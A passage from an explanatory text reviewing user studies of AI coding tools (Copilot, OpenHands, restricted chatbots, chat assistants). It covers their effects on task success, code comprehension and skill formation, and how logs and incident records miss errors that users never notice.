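Interfaces are hard to compare partly because people adapt to the model behind them. One participant with plain GPT-3 found that "cancer is caused by" worked better than "what causes cancer?", and so learned to use a question box as a completion tool. The crossword program, by contrast, looked like a chat and displayed the earlier messages, but sent the model only the latest one. A study that labels its conditions "completion" and "chat" can therefore be comparing something else.

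### Copilot and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The participants were 20 students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order and on the same type of task. The tasks were to collect and analyse data from the web, add a feature to existing software, or fix a bug. For the data and bug tasks, the researchers chose problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that the students had something to contribute.

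Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands (p = 0.02). For correct solutions, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands. The agent saved them much of this time by doing chores such as installing the right software packages.

The claim that agents halved the effort depends on how the researchers measured effort. They counted the whole session with Copilot, but with OpenHands they counted only the time from when the agent stopped until the student's next message restarted it. With the agent's working time included, the OpenHands average was 27.9 minutes. A student who did something else while the agent worked would have saved about 13 minutes compared with Copilot, but one who watched it closely would have saved nothing. The averages also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common with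 Copilot.

Students found OpenHands less mentally demanding, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The overall preference for Copilot on this question fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student said the agent's changes seemed "kind of hidden", and another had to ask it whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. A student who preferred reviewing Copilot's answers said its bad code and errors helped them understand the changes.

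The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. OpenHands always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between several models for its chat panel, though Chen and colleagues considered these models similarly capable. Copilot also combines completion with chat, and its panel had an agent mode in which users approved the proposed changes. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The study is better evidence about what happened when regular Copilot users first tried an agent in spring 2025 than about agents in general.

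### An agent and a restricted chatbot

In a more recent experiment, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned computer science students to an agent or a chatbot, both running on the same model, GPT-4.1, and analysed the work of 54 of them. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a variation of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. They then answered questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from short excerpts in some questions. Finally, both groups had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, using the chatbot.

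Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but understood their code less well.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The groups differed most in recognising their own code, which is easier for someone who has typed it. They did about equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is closer to what a person needs to do when looking for an error. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy. This seems doubtful, because a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the chatbot group scored higher on all three other kinds of question. The gap in explaining what a part of the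 code was for is stronger evidence that the agent's users had lost some understanding.

Their lower comprehension might have made the next task harder, but they also started it with better code. The researchers estimated how these effects combined. If a program that meets all the new requirements scores 1, the agent's total effect on the second task is

0.065 + 0.177 − 0.204 = 0.038.

The 0.177 is the estimated gain from starting with more accurate code, the −0.204 is the estimated loss from understanding it less well, and the 0.065 is any remaining effect. The first two almost cancel, and all three add up to an advantage of about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from −16 to +24 points, so the true effect could be sizeable in either direction. The split between the causes is less certain than the total, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools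 but not the students' understanding of their code.

The chatbot in this experiment was also very different from an ordinary one. It couldn't see the student's code, provided only generic snippets of a few lines, and refused to write the game or debug code that the student pasted in. The experiment therefore compares having an agent write the code with writing most of it oneself. The shop owner's chatbot, however, gives her a complete program that she can paste into a file without reading, so the results don't show that she would understand it any better than one written by an agent.

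Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully tended to show better comprehension. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who accepted them implicitly by sending another prompt. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, which may explain some of the difference. Their average was still below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

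### Learning with a chat assistant

Chat can also reduce understanding when the assistant is allowed to write the whole answer. In an experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could read their code and write the full solution, and half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

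The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, which came out of its fellowship programme. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a user needs to recognise a mistake in a model's code. This may be because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

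Quiz scores differed widely with how programmers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. More motivated programmers may both ask better questions and learn more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that the random assignment establishes the average effect of having AI, but the comparison between styles of use is only descriptive.

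Shen and Tamkin expect agents and autocomplete to harm learning even more than chat does, because users don't have to think about how to word a question, but their experiment didn't test this. The lower comprehension among agent users in the website experiment fits their prediction, though that experiment measured how well students understood their own code, not whether they learned skills they could use in another project.

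Other studies also find that people's performance with AI overstates what they can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor improved performance on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. These participants chose whether to ask for help, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand.

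A user who learns less may have less control over later work, even if the first result is better. The shop owner could get a correct script today and be unable to spot the wrong column in next month's version. None of these experiments followed people for months, and the quiz on Trio came right after the tasks. It is still unclear how much of the loss lasts, or whether people make up for it once they need the skill.

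### What each method can show

Experiments with people are only one way to compare interfaces, and each method leaves out something that matters for control or visibility.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study | Whether changing the tool causes a difference | Long projects, real stakes and rare errors |
| Usage logs | What people do in their own work | Why they chose a tool, and errors nobody noticed |
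| Incident database | Which kinds of harm can occur | How often use goes well, and harm nobody reported |
| Benchmark | How often a system passes a fixed set of tests | The user's influence on the result |
| Simulated users | How a system responds when one condition changes | Whether a person would notice, tire or give up |

Random assignment is the main strength of laboratory studies, but people don't always stay in the group they were assigned to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite clearer warnings. If a share c of the control group behaves exactly like the AI group, the measured difference is (1 − c) times the true one, so a true gap of 17 points would appear as 11 if c were 35%. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.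 Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot partly to avoid this problem, which made the groups easier to keep apart but the chatbot less realistic.

Logs cover far more people than experiments do and include work those people care about, but users choose both the tool and the task. Anthropic reports that an earlier study of its Claude logs found that AI could speed up some tasks by 80%, while the Trio experiment found no significant time saving. Both results can be right because the studies addressed different questions. The company explains that the earlier study looked at tasks for which people already had the skills. People may also bring the tasks that AI handles well to a chatbot and do the rest themselves.

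With benchmarks, researchers can compare every output with a known answer or run tests on it, so they can count errors that a user would have missed, as long as the tests cover them. But the model that scores best may not be the best one to work with, as the quiz experiment showed, and a score doesn't show who would catch the remaining errors.

Simulated users let researchers repeat the same session hundreds of times and change a single detail. This helps show how a model responds to a vague request or a refusal. Simulated users are poorly suited to studying oversight because the researchers decide how attentive the user is, as they did in the incident replications.

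### Errors that never enter the record

For questions about visibility, the most serious bias in logs and incident databases is that an error has to be noticed before anyone can record it. If people complete N tasks with an error rate of e, someone notices each error with probability d, and a noticed error enters the record with probability r, the expected number of recorded errors is

N × e × d × r.

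When errors are recorded only if users notice them, the record is least complete for tools whose errors are hardest to see. Suppose a chat tool makes errors in 10 of 100 tasks and users notice half of them, while an agent makes errors in 20 of 100 tasks and users notice a tenth. A record of every noticed error would list five for the chat tool and two for the agent, so the agent would look more than twice as reliable even though it made twice as many errors.

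For the same reason, the coding logs can't show whether agents made fewer mistakes at the command line, where developers objected less often than in an editor.

Incident databases filter errors differently, because they mainly receive errors that somebody missed at first, discovered later and considered serious enough to publicise. Nobody files a report if the shop owner corrects the wrong rule before running the script, or if João Silva's record disappears and neither he nor the shop ever finds out. An emptied database is much more likely to be discovered and publicised than one missing customer record, so a collection of incidents can make sudden, obvious failures seem more typical of agents than they are.

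Collecting more complaints doesn't remove this bias, but checking a random sample of apparently successful work can reduce it. Suppose users complain about 20 of 1,000 agent runs. An auditor thoroughly checks 100 of the other 980 and finds errors in five. At that rate, about 49 of the 980 contain errors, so users complained about only 20 of roughly 69 faulty runs. With a sample this small, the number of faulty runs that drew no complaint could plausibly be from about 16 to 110.

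An auditor can miss errors too, especially if she has only the agent's own records and doesn't know what the user wanted. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know the right answer in advance, but this shows only how well people find the kinds of error that were planted.
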